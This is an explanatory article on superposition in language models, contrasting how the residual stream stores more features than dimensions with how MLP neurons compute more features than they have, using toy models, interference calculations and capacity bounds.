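# Bottleneck superposition in the residual stream and neuron superposition in MLP layers

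## The residual stream, MLP neurons and the two kinds of superposition

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all of them are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and update it layer by layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and internal activity to try to work out what algorithm it runs. Much of their work concerns features, which are properties of the text that a model represents, such as that the text is Python code or that the current token ends the phrase "Eiffel Tower".

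Models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. It can happen in two places. The first is the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. There, the model stores features it has already computed in a vector that has fewer dimensions than there are features. The second is the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, where the model computes new features with simple nonlinear units called neurons. Superposition there means that features share neurons while the layer is computing them.

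### One token through one MLP layer

Pythia 1B, one of 16 language models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released in *Pythia* for research, is a convenient example. It has a billion parameters, 16 layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. It is small and old by the standards of 2026, but its MLP layers have the classic form.

Each token enters as an embedding, a vector of 2,048 numbers that the model looks up in a table. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and the MLP processes each position separately.

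| Step | Operation | Width afterwards | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalise | Rescale a copy of the stream vector to a standard size | 2,048 | Up to one scaling factor per vector |
| Read | Multiply by the input matrix, add a constant | 8,192 | Yes, apart from the constant |
| Activate | Apply a nonlinear function to each number separately | 8,192 | No |
| Write | Multiply by the output matrix, add a constant | 2,048 | Yes, apart from the constant |
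| Add | Add the result to the residual stream | 2,048 | Yes |

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained small classifiers on the neurons of seven Pythia models. Leaving attention aside, they write the whole update as one equation, which in simplified notation is

x_new = x + W_out · GELU(W_in · norm(x) + b_in) + b_out.

GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neurons are the 8,192 numbers that GELU outputs. Gurnee and colleagues use the word only for these, not for coordinates of the residual stream. Many newer models have gated MLPs, which multiply two sets of numbers together at this point, and a neuron in these models is one coordinate of the product.

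The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons reading from it and writing to it. One MLP layer has four neurons for every residual dimension, and the 16 layers together have 131,072 neurons, or 64 per dimension. Halfway through the model, 65,536 neurons have already written to the stream and another 65,536 have yet to read from it, all through the same 2,048 dimensions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the source of the now common picture of the stream as a communication channel, gives the same count for the middle of a 50-layer model as 100 neurons per dimension on each side. The paper also reports hints that some neurons clear space in the stream. Such a neuron's output weights point almost opposite to its input weights, so it writes back the negative of what it read.

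The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues against the common description of the stream as linear. If we add a vector v to the stream at one layer, later layers do not simply shift by v, or by any simple function of v, because every MLP and normalisation in between is nonlinear. This is correct, and it means that an edit to the stream may not have predictable effects far downstream. Bottleneck superposition needs only the weaker property that no nonlinearity acts on the stream's coordinates one by one. The note also argues that layers do not write linearly, but its argument places a normalisation after the output matrix. In the equation for Pythia, the normalisation comes before the input matrix, so the neurons add a plain weighted sum of their output vectors to the stream. Layers do read the stream through a normalisation, but Elhage and colleagues show that nearly all of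 it can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The remaining step divides the whole vector by a single number, which changes the size of every readout but not their proportions.

### Features, directions and interference

The field has no agreed definition of a feature. Gurnee and colleagues use the term for an interpretable property of the input that most humans would recognise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without committing to any. A workable compromise is to define a feature as a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not humans have a word for it.

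Most work on superposition also assumes that each feature has a direction in activation space and a strength, which measures how much of the feature is present. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on have directions w₁, w₂, w₃ and strengths f₁, f₂, f₃, the activation vector is the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + … The features may be very complicated functions of the text, and only the step from strengths to vector is linear. The assumption is natural for a transformer, since most of its computation is matrix multiplication. A later layer can read a feature by projecting the vector onto the feature's direction, which is the simplest kind of readout.

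A space of 2,048 dimensions has at most 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a readout of one feature also picks up part of another, an error called interference. For example, if two features have unit-length directions with a dot product of 0.1, and the second is active at strength 3 while the first is absent, a readout of the first gives 0.3 instead of 0.

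How much interference between features harms the network depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input. If two independent features are each active on one token in a thousand, both are active together on one token in a million. Gurnee and colleagues separate two cases. When only one feature is present, the network has to distinguish its strong signal from the weak interference it causes with other features, and a nonlinear threshold does this well. When both are present, the network has to detect each one without mistaking their sum for a single feature at double strength. This is much harder, but also much rarer when features are sparse.

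### Why the neuron axes matter and the residual axes hardly do

Elhage and colleagues call a basis (a set of coordinate axes) privileged when something about the architecture makes those axes special. MLP neurons have a privileged basis, but the residual stream, at least in principle, does not.

The individual coordinates of the 2,048-dimensional residual stream have no special role, because the stream can be rotated without changing the model's predictions. Suppose we first fold the per-coordinate parts of the normalisation into the matrices that read from the stream. We can then apply any rotation R to the embeddings and to the output of every matrix that writes to the stream, so that the stream carries Rx in place of x. If we also multiply every reading matrix by the inverse rotation, R⁻¹, a reading layer computes W_in R⁻¹ R x = W_in x. Every neuron receives the same input as before, although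 each coordinate of the stream now holds a different mixture of the old ones.

The same trick fails on neurons because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. For example, two ReLU neurons with inputs of 1 and −1 output 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees turns them into √2 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. ReLU no longer clips the negative input, and no output matrix can correct this for all inputs. Neurons can be reordered without changing the model, but not mixed.

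In practice the residual axes are not perfectly ordinary. The engineer Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They then went through the suspects:

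- They replaced the normalisation with a version that treats all axes alike. The outliers stayed.
- They rotated the stream of a trained model at random, to see whether the rounding of numbers in the computer's memory mattered. The test loss, about 3.02 nats, barely moved.
- They trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the ordinary one, and the values in their streams had no outliers beyond what arbitrary axes would give.

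The remaining candidate is the optimiser. Most transformers train with Adam, which scales each weight's update by the history of that weight's own gradients and so treats the axes in which the weights are stored as special. Elhage and colleagues attribute the slight privilege of the residual axes to Adam only tentatively, because they did not train a model without it. The follow-up post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* gives the reason for suspecting Adam. Rotating a network's parameters, training it by plain stochastic gradient descent and undoing the rotation produces the same model as training without the rotation. Doing the same with Adam produces a different model. These experiments count heavily against the number format as the cause, though it was a reasonable guess. The privilege of the residual axes seems to be a by-product of training that the model does not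 need, unlike the privilege of the neuron axes, which is part of the function the network computes.

### Where the two terms came from

The distinction grew out of a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which introduced the term "bottleneck activation" for any activation with fewer dimensions than the activations on either side of it. Their main example was the residual stream, and they already described the layers as communicating through it "in superposition". They expected bottleneck activations to be unusually hard to interpret, so they preferred to study the weights that connect one layer to another through the stream.

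Attention heads contain further bottlenecks. Each of the eight heads in a Pythia 1B layer has 256 dimensions. To move information, a head multiplies the 2,048 numbers at a source token by a matrix to get a value vector of 256 numbers. It then combines the value vectors of the tokens it attends to and uses another matrix to write the result to the 2,048 numbers at the destination token. Everything the head carries from one token to another must therefore fit into 256 numbers. Queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products decide which tokens a head attends to, also have 256 dimensions. None of these vectors passes through an elementwise nonlinearity, so in the basic transformer none of them has a privileged basis. Pythia's queries and keys are a partial exception, because its method of encoding position rotates fixed pairs of their coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position.

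Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 paper, coined both terms. His reference work for newcomers, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, links "bottleneck dimension superposition" to storage and "neuron superposition" to computation. He finds the bottleneck kind unsurprising because a model with 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 768 residual dimensions almost has to have more features than dimensions. Neuron superposition means using n nonlinearities to compute more than n features. Nanda considers it harder to reason about. In a bottleneck, features interfere only because their directions overlap. When several features contribute to a neuron, they are mixed before a nonlinear function, so a change in one affects the others in ways that are difficult to track. He says he has no idea whether neuron superposition is also harder for models to handle.

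Gurnee and colleagues, including Nanda, gave the two kinds more formal names, representational and computational superposition. In representational superposition, the model compresses features it has already computed so that later layers can recover them. In computational superposition, it extracts or computes with more features than there are dimensions. Neuron superposition is one instance of this, and attention heads may provide another if together they implement more small lookup rules than there are heads.

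Both names remain in use, though writers define them slightly differently. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) defines computational superposition as one component of the network performing several distinct operations at the same time. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than the output features it produces. Nanda's definition instead counts the features represented in the neuron activations. If the 8,192 neurons of a Pythia 1B layer only relayed 10,000 features that earlier layers had computed, the layer would meet his definition without doing any meaningful computation. The stricter definition, which requires the layer to produce the features itself, is more useful because it distinguishes neuron superposition from storing features in a different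 place.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is different from polysemanticity, though people often treat the two words as synonyms. Polysemanticity is something we observe in a single neuron when it responds to several unrelated features, such as pictures of dice and pictures of poets. Superposition is a claim about a whole space, and it is one possible explanation for polysemanticity.

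A layer with two neurons and two features shows the difference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and the methods, use this example. Let feature A lie along the axis of neuron 1 and feature B along the axis of neuron 2, so that each neuron has one meaning. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Feature A becomes (0.71, 0.71) and feature B becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features: A raises the two of them together, while B lowers neuron 1 and raises neuron 2. Yet the directions are still perpendicular. Add the two neurons' values and divide by √2, and the result is the exact strength of A. Subtract neuron 1 from neuron 2, divide by √2, and the result is the exact strength of B. There is no interference, and there are only as many features as dimensions. (A real ReLU neuron cannot go below zero, so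 it would need a constant offset to hold this code.)

A third feature creates superposition because three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other. At least one pair must overlap, and no rotation of the axes will separate them. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of feature directions, not neurons. They require that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover each feature's strength to a chosen accuracy. Without the second condition, any set of overlapping directions would count, even one from which no later layer could recover any feature.

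If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must represent several features. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can also come from a rotated code or from the arithmetic a layer is doing. For example, a small network can multiply two numbers x and y by approximating (x + y)²/4 and subtracting an approximation of (x − y)²/4. All of its neurons then respond to both x and y, though the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition.

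Conversely, a layer can be in superposition even if no feature is spread over several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels, for a total of 200 features. Since code and romance rarely appear together, a later layer could use context already in the residual stream to determine which of a neuron's two features is active.

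Studying a single neuron can show that it is polysemantic, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that showing superposition requires identifying more features than there are neurons. The idea of a polysemantic coordinate has little use in the residual stream, because nothing gives the coordinates a meaning of their own.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The examples so far used known feature directions. Researchers studying a trained model have to estimate these directions from its activations or weights.

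A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct the activation vectors at one site in the model, each as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Its units, called latents, are candidate features, but a good reconstruction does not prove that the model uses them.

A transcoder is also a wide, sparsely active network, but it takes an MLP layer's input and learns to reproduce that layer's output. It approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes a single vector.

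## How the residual stream stores more features than it has dimensions

Suppose for now that we know every feature's direction and have nothing to estimate. The sum of strengths times directions from the previous section then becomes a single matrix multiplication. The list f holds the strengths of all m features, and the columns of the matrix W are their directions, each with unit length. The stored vector has d numbers, the width of the residual stream:

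h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ.

In superposition, the number of features m is larger than the number of dimensions d, so mapping the feature values f into the residual stream with W would lose information if f could be any list of m numbers. Sparsity makes storage possible because only k features are active on any one input, and k is far smaller than m.

### The error in reading one feature

To read feature i, a later layer projects h onto wᵢ. Because wᵢ · wᵢ = 1, the result is

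wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), summed over every j other than i.

The first term is the correct strength and the sum is the interference. Inactive features add nothing, however many of them there are.

Random directions give a sense of the size. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is as often negative as positive, and its typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.036 in 768 dimensions. If 50 other features are active at strength 1, the readout picks up 50 such numbers. They would add up to 1.8 if they all had the same sign. With random signs they largely cancel, and the typical error is √50 × 0.036, or about 0.26. For k other active features at strength 1 it is √(k/d):

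| Other active features | Width 768 | Width 2,048 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Making the stream four times wider halves the error, and having four times as many active features doubles it.

Whether an error of 0.26 matters depends on how many features a model stores. Suppose there are 100,000 on/off features and a later layer treats any reading above 0.5 as "present". At width 768 with 50 features active, about 2.5% of the absent features will read above 0.5 by chance, which is roughly 2,500 false positives. At width 2,048 the number falls to about 70, and at width 8,192 there are practically none.

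Arranging the directions better than random can barely reduce the average overlap. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the limit for m features in d dimensions. The responses of every readout to every feature form an m × m table, scaled so that each readout responds to its own feature with exactly 1. The table is the product of an m × d matrix and a d × m matrix, so its rank is at most d. Because the rank is this low and the diagonal entries are all 1, the squares of the other entries must average at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). For 50,000 features in 768 dimensions, this means a typical overlap of at least 0.0358, against 0.0361 for random directions. When Borobia and colleagues paired random directions with the best linear readout, they came within 0.05% of the limit on the mean square. A trained model that comes close to the limit has therefore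 not necessarily learned an efficient arrangement. Training can still change which features overlap, and with which sign.

### A toy model in which training chooses the directions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features and then restore it. The input x is synthetic. Each of its entries is one feature, which is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the input to h = Wx. The output is

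x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

which projects h onto each feature's direction, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. The ReLU stands in for the nonlinear function that usually follows when a real network uses a feature. Training minimises the squared error of each feature multiplied by its importance, a fixed number that represents how much the feature would help a real model's predictions.

A network with two dimensions and five features of different importance represents more of the features as they become sparser. If the features are dense, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it keeps four features as two antipodal pairs, meaning the two features in each pair point in exactly opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

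The same network without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues explain this by splitting its loss into two parts:

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)², the second sum running over all pairs with i ≠ j.

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the length of wᵢ can now vary. The first part falls as the network represents more features. The second part is the loss from interference, and in a linear network it always cancels the gain from an extra feature. With a ReLU, much of this interference adds no loss. If only one feature is active and another feature's direction has a negative dot product with the active feature's direction, the second feature's reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct because that feature is absent. A negative constant b does the same for small positive readings, although it also lowers the readings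 of features that are present.

### Two features in one dimension

An antipodal pair is small enough to work out in full. Let feature 1 have direction +1 and feature 2 direction −1 in a space with a single dimension, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Read feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h). If each feature is independently present at strength 1 on 1% of inputs, there are four cases:

| Present | Share of inputs | h | Reading of features 1 and 2 |
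|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0 and 0, correct |
| Only feature 1 | 0.99% | 1 | 1 and 0, correct |
| Only feature 2 | 0.99% | −1 | 0 and 1, correct |
| Both | 0.01% | 0 | 0 and 0, both wrong |

Nanda sums this up by saying that the pair is useful 2% of the time and terrible 0.01% of the time.

The two middle rows show what Gurnee and colleagues call alternating interference, which the ReLU removes completely here. The last row shows their other case, simultaneous interference, where the two features cancel and no readout can recover them.

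If each feature is present with a small probability p, alternating interference occurs on about 2p of inputs and simultaneous interference on p². The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to p. Making features ten times rarer therefore reduces the benefit and the alternating interference by a factor of ten, but the simultaneous interference by a factor of a hundred. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that whether a model uses superposition depends mostly on the harm from simultaneous interference. Features that cannot occur together, such as the phrases "social security" and "prime factors" ending at the same token, cause no simultaneous interference.

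The same arithmetic shows when sharing is worthwhile. Let the two features have importances I₁ and I₂, with I₂ the smaller. If the network gives feature 1 the whole dimension and always reads feature 2 as zero, the expected loss is I₂p. If they share, it is (I₁ + I₂)p². Sharing is better when p is below I₂/(I₁ + I₂). For equally important features the threshold is one half, and if one is ten times as important as the other it is about 9%. (Reading the dropped feature as its average value instead of zero makes dropping slightly cheaper and lowers the threshold.)

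Elhage and colleagues tested the same choice by training ten networks at each of many settings, with the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. The networks either ignored one feature or stored the two as an antipodal pair, and the switch between these solutions was abrupt. They also calculated the best solution and found the same sharp boundaries.

With more dimensions, the features often formed small groups, such as pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, with no overlap between groups. A pair has half a dimension per feature, and a pentagon has two fifths. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is partly peculiar to their model. Shi and colleagues give good reason to agree, reporting that a related toy model with a quadratic loss tends to form one large block of overlapping features instead.

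### Linear and nonlinear readouts

The antipodal pair works only because its readout is nonlinear. A linear readout of feature 1 must be a multiple of h plus a constant. The best one in the example is h/2 + 0.01, which gives 0.51 when only feature 1 is present and −0.49 when only feature 2 is. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout explains exactly half of the feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout leaves a fraction p/(1 − p) of the variance unexplained, so it explains 99% at p = 1% and approaches perfect recovery as p goes to zero.

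If m features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a result in the survey by Shi and colleagues implies that linear readouts from d dimensions can explain at most d/m of the variance on average. This limit is one half for two features in one dimension and about 1.5% for 50,000 features in 768 dimensions.

Explained variance can understate how useful linear readouts are for rare features. A feature that is present, with value 1, on one input in a thousand has a variance of only about 0.001. An error of 0.08 on every input has a mean square of about 0.006, several times larger, but readings near 0 and near 1 are still easy to tell apart. A neuron can project the stream onto the feature's direction and use its nonlinear function to remove the small errors. For the same reason, a poor score from a linear probe (a linear readout that researchers fit to a model's activations) does not show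 that a feature is missing.

Some information stored in superposition can't be recovered by any readout. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −½. If one feature is active, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly at any strength. If two are active at strength 1, the readout gives ½ for each. If all three are active at equal strength, their directions sum to zero, and the stored vector is the same as when no feature is active.

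### How wide the stream must be

How many dimensions a model needs depends on what the readout may do and on which inputs it has to handle. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, studies plain projection with random directions. Take any fixed set of k active features with strengths between −1 and 1. If there is no other noise, all m readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

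d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The guarantee covers both false positives and false negatives in reading whether a feature is present. The formula is somewhat conservative. Vompa also derived a closer estimate by assuming that the interference is normally distributed, and compared it with 40,000 simulated readings per setting. The estimate approached the simulated failure rate as failures became rare.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, set a much stricter requirement. Their readout is also linear, but a single set of directions and readouts must work for every possible combination of k active features. Random directions achieve this with a width proportional to (k²/ε²) log m. For a fixed ε, any choice of directions and linear readouts needs a width of at least a constant times (k²/log k) log(m/k), provided m is large compared with k³.

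The difference between k and k² comes from the signs of the overlaps. In a typical combination the signs are mixed and the error grows like √k, while in the worst combination all k overlaps have the same sign and the error grows like k. Since each overlap is about 1/√d, keeping the error fixed requires d to grow like k in the typical case and like k² in the worst case.

Garg and colleagues prove the lower bound by showing that if the stream is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes noticeably. Then 2k other features must interfere with the same readout, and at least k of them shift its value in the same direction. Activating those k together produces an error larger than ε. The proof also covers readouts that point in a different direction from the feature they read. Such readouts can be useful because feature directions may overlap heavily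 with one another, as long as each readout overlaps little with the directions of other features.

For on/off features, the worst-case bound still applies after adding a constant and a ReLU to each readout. A ReLU never reverses order, so an absent feature with a higher projection than a present one cannot end up with a lower reading. The ReLU helps with the antipodal pair because the combination that causes errors is rare, but the worst-case bound does not depend on how often a combination occurs.

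A sparse solver, an algorithm that searches for a short list of active features that together produce h, can handle every combination with far fewer dimensions. One standard version, basis pursuit, picks the f that satisfies h = Wf and whose strengths have the smallest total absolute value. Garg and colleagues cite classical results from compressed sensing, the mathematical study of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, which show that a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover every k-sparse f exactly. Exact recovery requires the full list of directions, an h free of noise, and a W that roughly preserves the lengths of all sparse vectors, as suitable random matrices do.

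The table gives these results for 100,000 features and an allowed error of 0.5. For the two linear readouts, random directions succeed with 99% probability.

| Readout | Works for | Width for k = 10 | Width for k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | A given combination, with high probability | 1,300 | 6,700 |
| One linear map | Every combination at once | 22,000 | 550,000 |
| Sparse solver | Every combination, exactly | 92 × a constant | 380 × a constant |

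These widths are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work. A width of 550,000 is larger than the number of features, so giving each feature its own dimension would provide the same guarantee with fewer dimensions.

The guarantee for a given combination of features seems the most relevant to a language model, which has to predict well on text that occurs, not on every conceivable mixture of features. A sparse solver is a less natural fit because each neuron computes one projection and applies one simple function to it. Vompa points out that transformers can in principle run an iterative solver over several layers, and so could pack features more densely than linear readouts allow, but this is not evidence that trained models do so.

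The number of active features matters much more than the number of stored ones. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) derives how many features fit at a fixed width and finds that the number grows exponentially in d/k. In a stream of 2,048 dimensions, with the same allowed error and probability as in the table, Vompa's formula guarantees room for about 660 million features if 10 are active at once. If 20 are active, it guarantees only 1,800, which is fewer than the number of dimensions. (These widths concern storage alone, and computing new features in an MLP layer is more expensive.)

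### Dense, correlated and finely graded features

The account so far assumes that features are rare, independent and either clearly on or clearly off, but many properties of text don't meet all of these conditions.

A dense feature interferes with its neighbours on a large share of inputs. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon of five features, each active 5% of the time, and varied how often one of them was active. When it was active more often, the other four moved away from it. When it was active about 2.5 times less often than the others, the network dropped it and stored the remaining four as two antipodal pairs. If all features are dense, the interference from sharing dimensions outweighs the benefit, and the network behaves much like principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions along which the data vary most.

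Correlated features break the assumption that errors have random signs and mostly cancel. In the toy model, features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions if there was room and neighboring directions if there wasn't. With even less room, they merged into a single direction representing their sum. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions.

Interference between correlated features can be helpful. Suppose two features are always active together at the same strength, and a network represents both with the same vector of length 1/√2. Each reading is then ½f₁ + ½f₂, which is exactly right because f₁ = f₂, and half of it comes from the other feature. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues call this constructive interference in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). To study it with real word statistics, they recorded which of 10,000 common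 words appeared in each passage of a Wikipedia corpus and trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues to compress these lists.

With few dimensions, or with a training penalty on large weights, words with related meanings formed clusters. The months of the year formed a circle, as they do in language models. In this network, "December" raised the value read out for "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancelled. A linear readout explained 98% of the variance of the month words, although no month was perpendicular to the others. The limit of d/m does not apply here because the features are correlated.

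Constructive interference makes a feature depend on its usual context. "Beatles" had almost no reading when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved its reading in 81% of the passages that contained it. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of a combination that a model still has to represent without the familiar context. Most words in the network did not rely on correlation alone. In a version with 800 dimensions, 522 of the most frequent words passed a test for linear recovery, and 4,073 needed the ReLU. The network is a toy model, but its data are more realistic than independent random features, and the results show that a large dot product between two related features isn't necessarily a defect.

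Finely graded features are harder to store than on/off features because a threshold cannot remove the error from them. With a typical error of 0.26, a layer can usually distinguish a strength of 1 from 0, but not 0.2 from 0. Gurnee and colleagues note that toy models fitted at most about five continuous features into two dimensions, and considerably more on/off ones, though they caution that the on/off features also excluded each other, so the comparison is not clean. They expect the difficulty to extend to some yes-or-no properties. For example, a text is either in French or not, but a model may combine many small clues and store something closer to a probability.

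Graded quantities can also produce patterns that look like superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another. The network learned two graded features that act as coordinates, so its representations of the 1,000 cities formed a map. When the researchers kept only the two directions that represent these features, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, and when they removed them it fell to 22%. Counting each city as a feature would suggest that 1,000 features share a plane, but the network needs only two features, which fit in two dimensions.

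## How an MLP layer computes more features than it has neurons

Sharing a neuron is harder than sharing directions in the residual stream because a neuron adds up its features before applying a nonlinear function. The effect of one feature then depends on which others are active.

A neuron that outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes the logical AND of two on/off features, giving 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. If the same neuron is also used for a second pair, it outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1). Turning on x₁ alone still leaves the output at 0. Turning on x₁ when x₂ is already on raises the output by 1, as intended, but turning it on when x₃ is already on has the same effect, which is interference. A layer that shares neurons between features therefore has to combine several neurons to cancel the interference or average it away.

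### Absolute values with shared neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues first put a ReLU on the hidden layer of a network trained to copy its input. The trained network mostly avoided using the nonlinearity. When the neurons had trainable biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU is linear. The researchers then trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires the nonlinearity. Two neurons can compute it exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

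If each feature had its own pair of neurons, 40 neurons could serve only 20 of the 100 features. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before it. When features were active on 30% of inputs or more, every neuron served a single feature. At 3%, a few neurons each served many of the less important features, and at 0.1% all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations all come from its main feature, so anyone who looked only at those would think the neuron had one meaning.

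Elhage and colleagues worked out how some of the shared neurons avoid serious errors. One neuron reads feature a with weight 2 and feature b with weight −½, and contributes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. Feature b barely disturbs the output for a, but a heavily disturbs the output for b. A second neuron corrects this by pushing b's output down whenever a is positive. The correction can overshoot without causing an error, because the network ends in a ReLU, which sets negative outputs to zero.

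The table works this out for a correcting neuron ReLU(a) that subtracts 5 times its value from b's output. (The 5 is an illustrative choice, and other neurons would handle negative a and positive b.)

| a, b | Shared neuron | Output for a (correct value) | Output for b (correct value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 (1) | 4 − 5, clipped to 0 (0) |
| 0, −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 (0) | 1 (1) |
| 1, −1 | 2.5 | 1.25 (1) | 5 − 5 = 0 (1) |

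Without the correcting neuron, b's output in the first row would be 4 instead of 0. With it, the error is large only when both features are active, as in the antipodal pair, but the arrangement takes an extra neuron. Elhage and colleagues found two instances of this pattern in the network they examined, along with a few weights that the pattern does not explain.

### All pairs from random subsets

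Absolute values involve one feature at a time, but Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a task that combines features. A layer receives m on/off inputs, of which at most k are active, and a linear readout of its neurons must give the AND of every pair. A language model could use such ANDs to recognise phrases like "Eiffel Tower", by checking that the current token is "Tower" and the previous token is "Eiffel". Other logical functions of two inputs can be computed from the inputs and their AND by addition and subtraction. For example, x₁ OR x₂ is x₁ + x₂ minus their AND.

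To compute the AND of every pair of inputs, Hänni and colleagues have each neuron read a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and add a constant of −1. The neuron's output is the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. The AND of two inputs can then be read by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Using a separate neuron for each pair would require 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs.

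A case with eight inputs, A to H, is small enough to do by hand if we choose the subsets carefully instead of at random. Let 14 neurons read these subsets:

ABCD, ABEF, ABGH, ACEG, ACFH, ADEH, ADFG, BCEH, BCFG, BDEG, BDFH, CDEF, CDGH, EFGH.

There are 28 pairs, twice the number of neurons, and each pair appears in exactly three subsets. When only A and B are active, the first three neurons each read two active inputs and output 1. All the other neurons read at most one active input and output 0.

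| Pair | Neurons that read both | Their outputs | Average | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | ABCD, ABEF, ABGH | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | ABCD, ACEG, ACFH | 1, 0, 0 | ⅓ | 0 |
| C and E | ACEG, BCEH, CDEF | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout for the false pair A and C is ⅓ because one of its three neurons also has B as an input. No false pair has a higher readout, so a threshold of ½ classifies all 28 pairs correctly, and the same holds for any other two active inputs. If C is also active, the neuron for ABCD outputs 2. The readout for the true pair A and B is then 4/3, but the readout for the false pair A and D is ⅔, so the threshold wrongly classifies A and D as true.

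Larger layers do better because each neuron can read a smaller share of the inputs. Let q be the probability that a neuron reads a given input. On average, the readings are as follows:

| State of the pair | Average reading | With k = 3 and q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | 1 + (k − 2)q | 1.1 |
| One active | (k − 1)q | 0.2 |
| Neither active | about k(k − 1)q²/2 | 0.03 |

With 10,000 neurons and q = 0.1, about 100 neurons read any given pair. Averaging over them typically keeps the reading for a pair with one active member within about 0.04 of 0.2, far from the threshold. The same neurons could cover all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 inputs, or about 50 pairs per neuron.

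Hänni and colleagues prove a stronger result, that one layer can work for every input with at most k active features. For a fixed k and a fixed error, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of log m. However, the power in the proof is eight, and Shi and colleagues calculate that (log m)^8 alone is about 25 billion when m is a million. The theorem describes what happens as m grows without limit and is not a practical estimate.

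The layer needs more neurons if its inputs are in superposition, as they are when it reads from the residual stream. Each neuron reads along the sum of its inputs' directions, so it picks up interference for all of them. If a neuron reads 100 features from a stream of 2,048 dimensions and three other features are active, the typical error in its input is √(300/2,048), or about 0.38, which is large for a neuron that has to distinguish one active input from two. Hänni and colleagues show that one layer can still do the task. The width it needs grows roughly like √m in their theorem and like m^(2/3) in their abstract, both far below the m²/2 that separate neurons would need.

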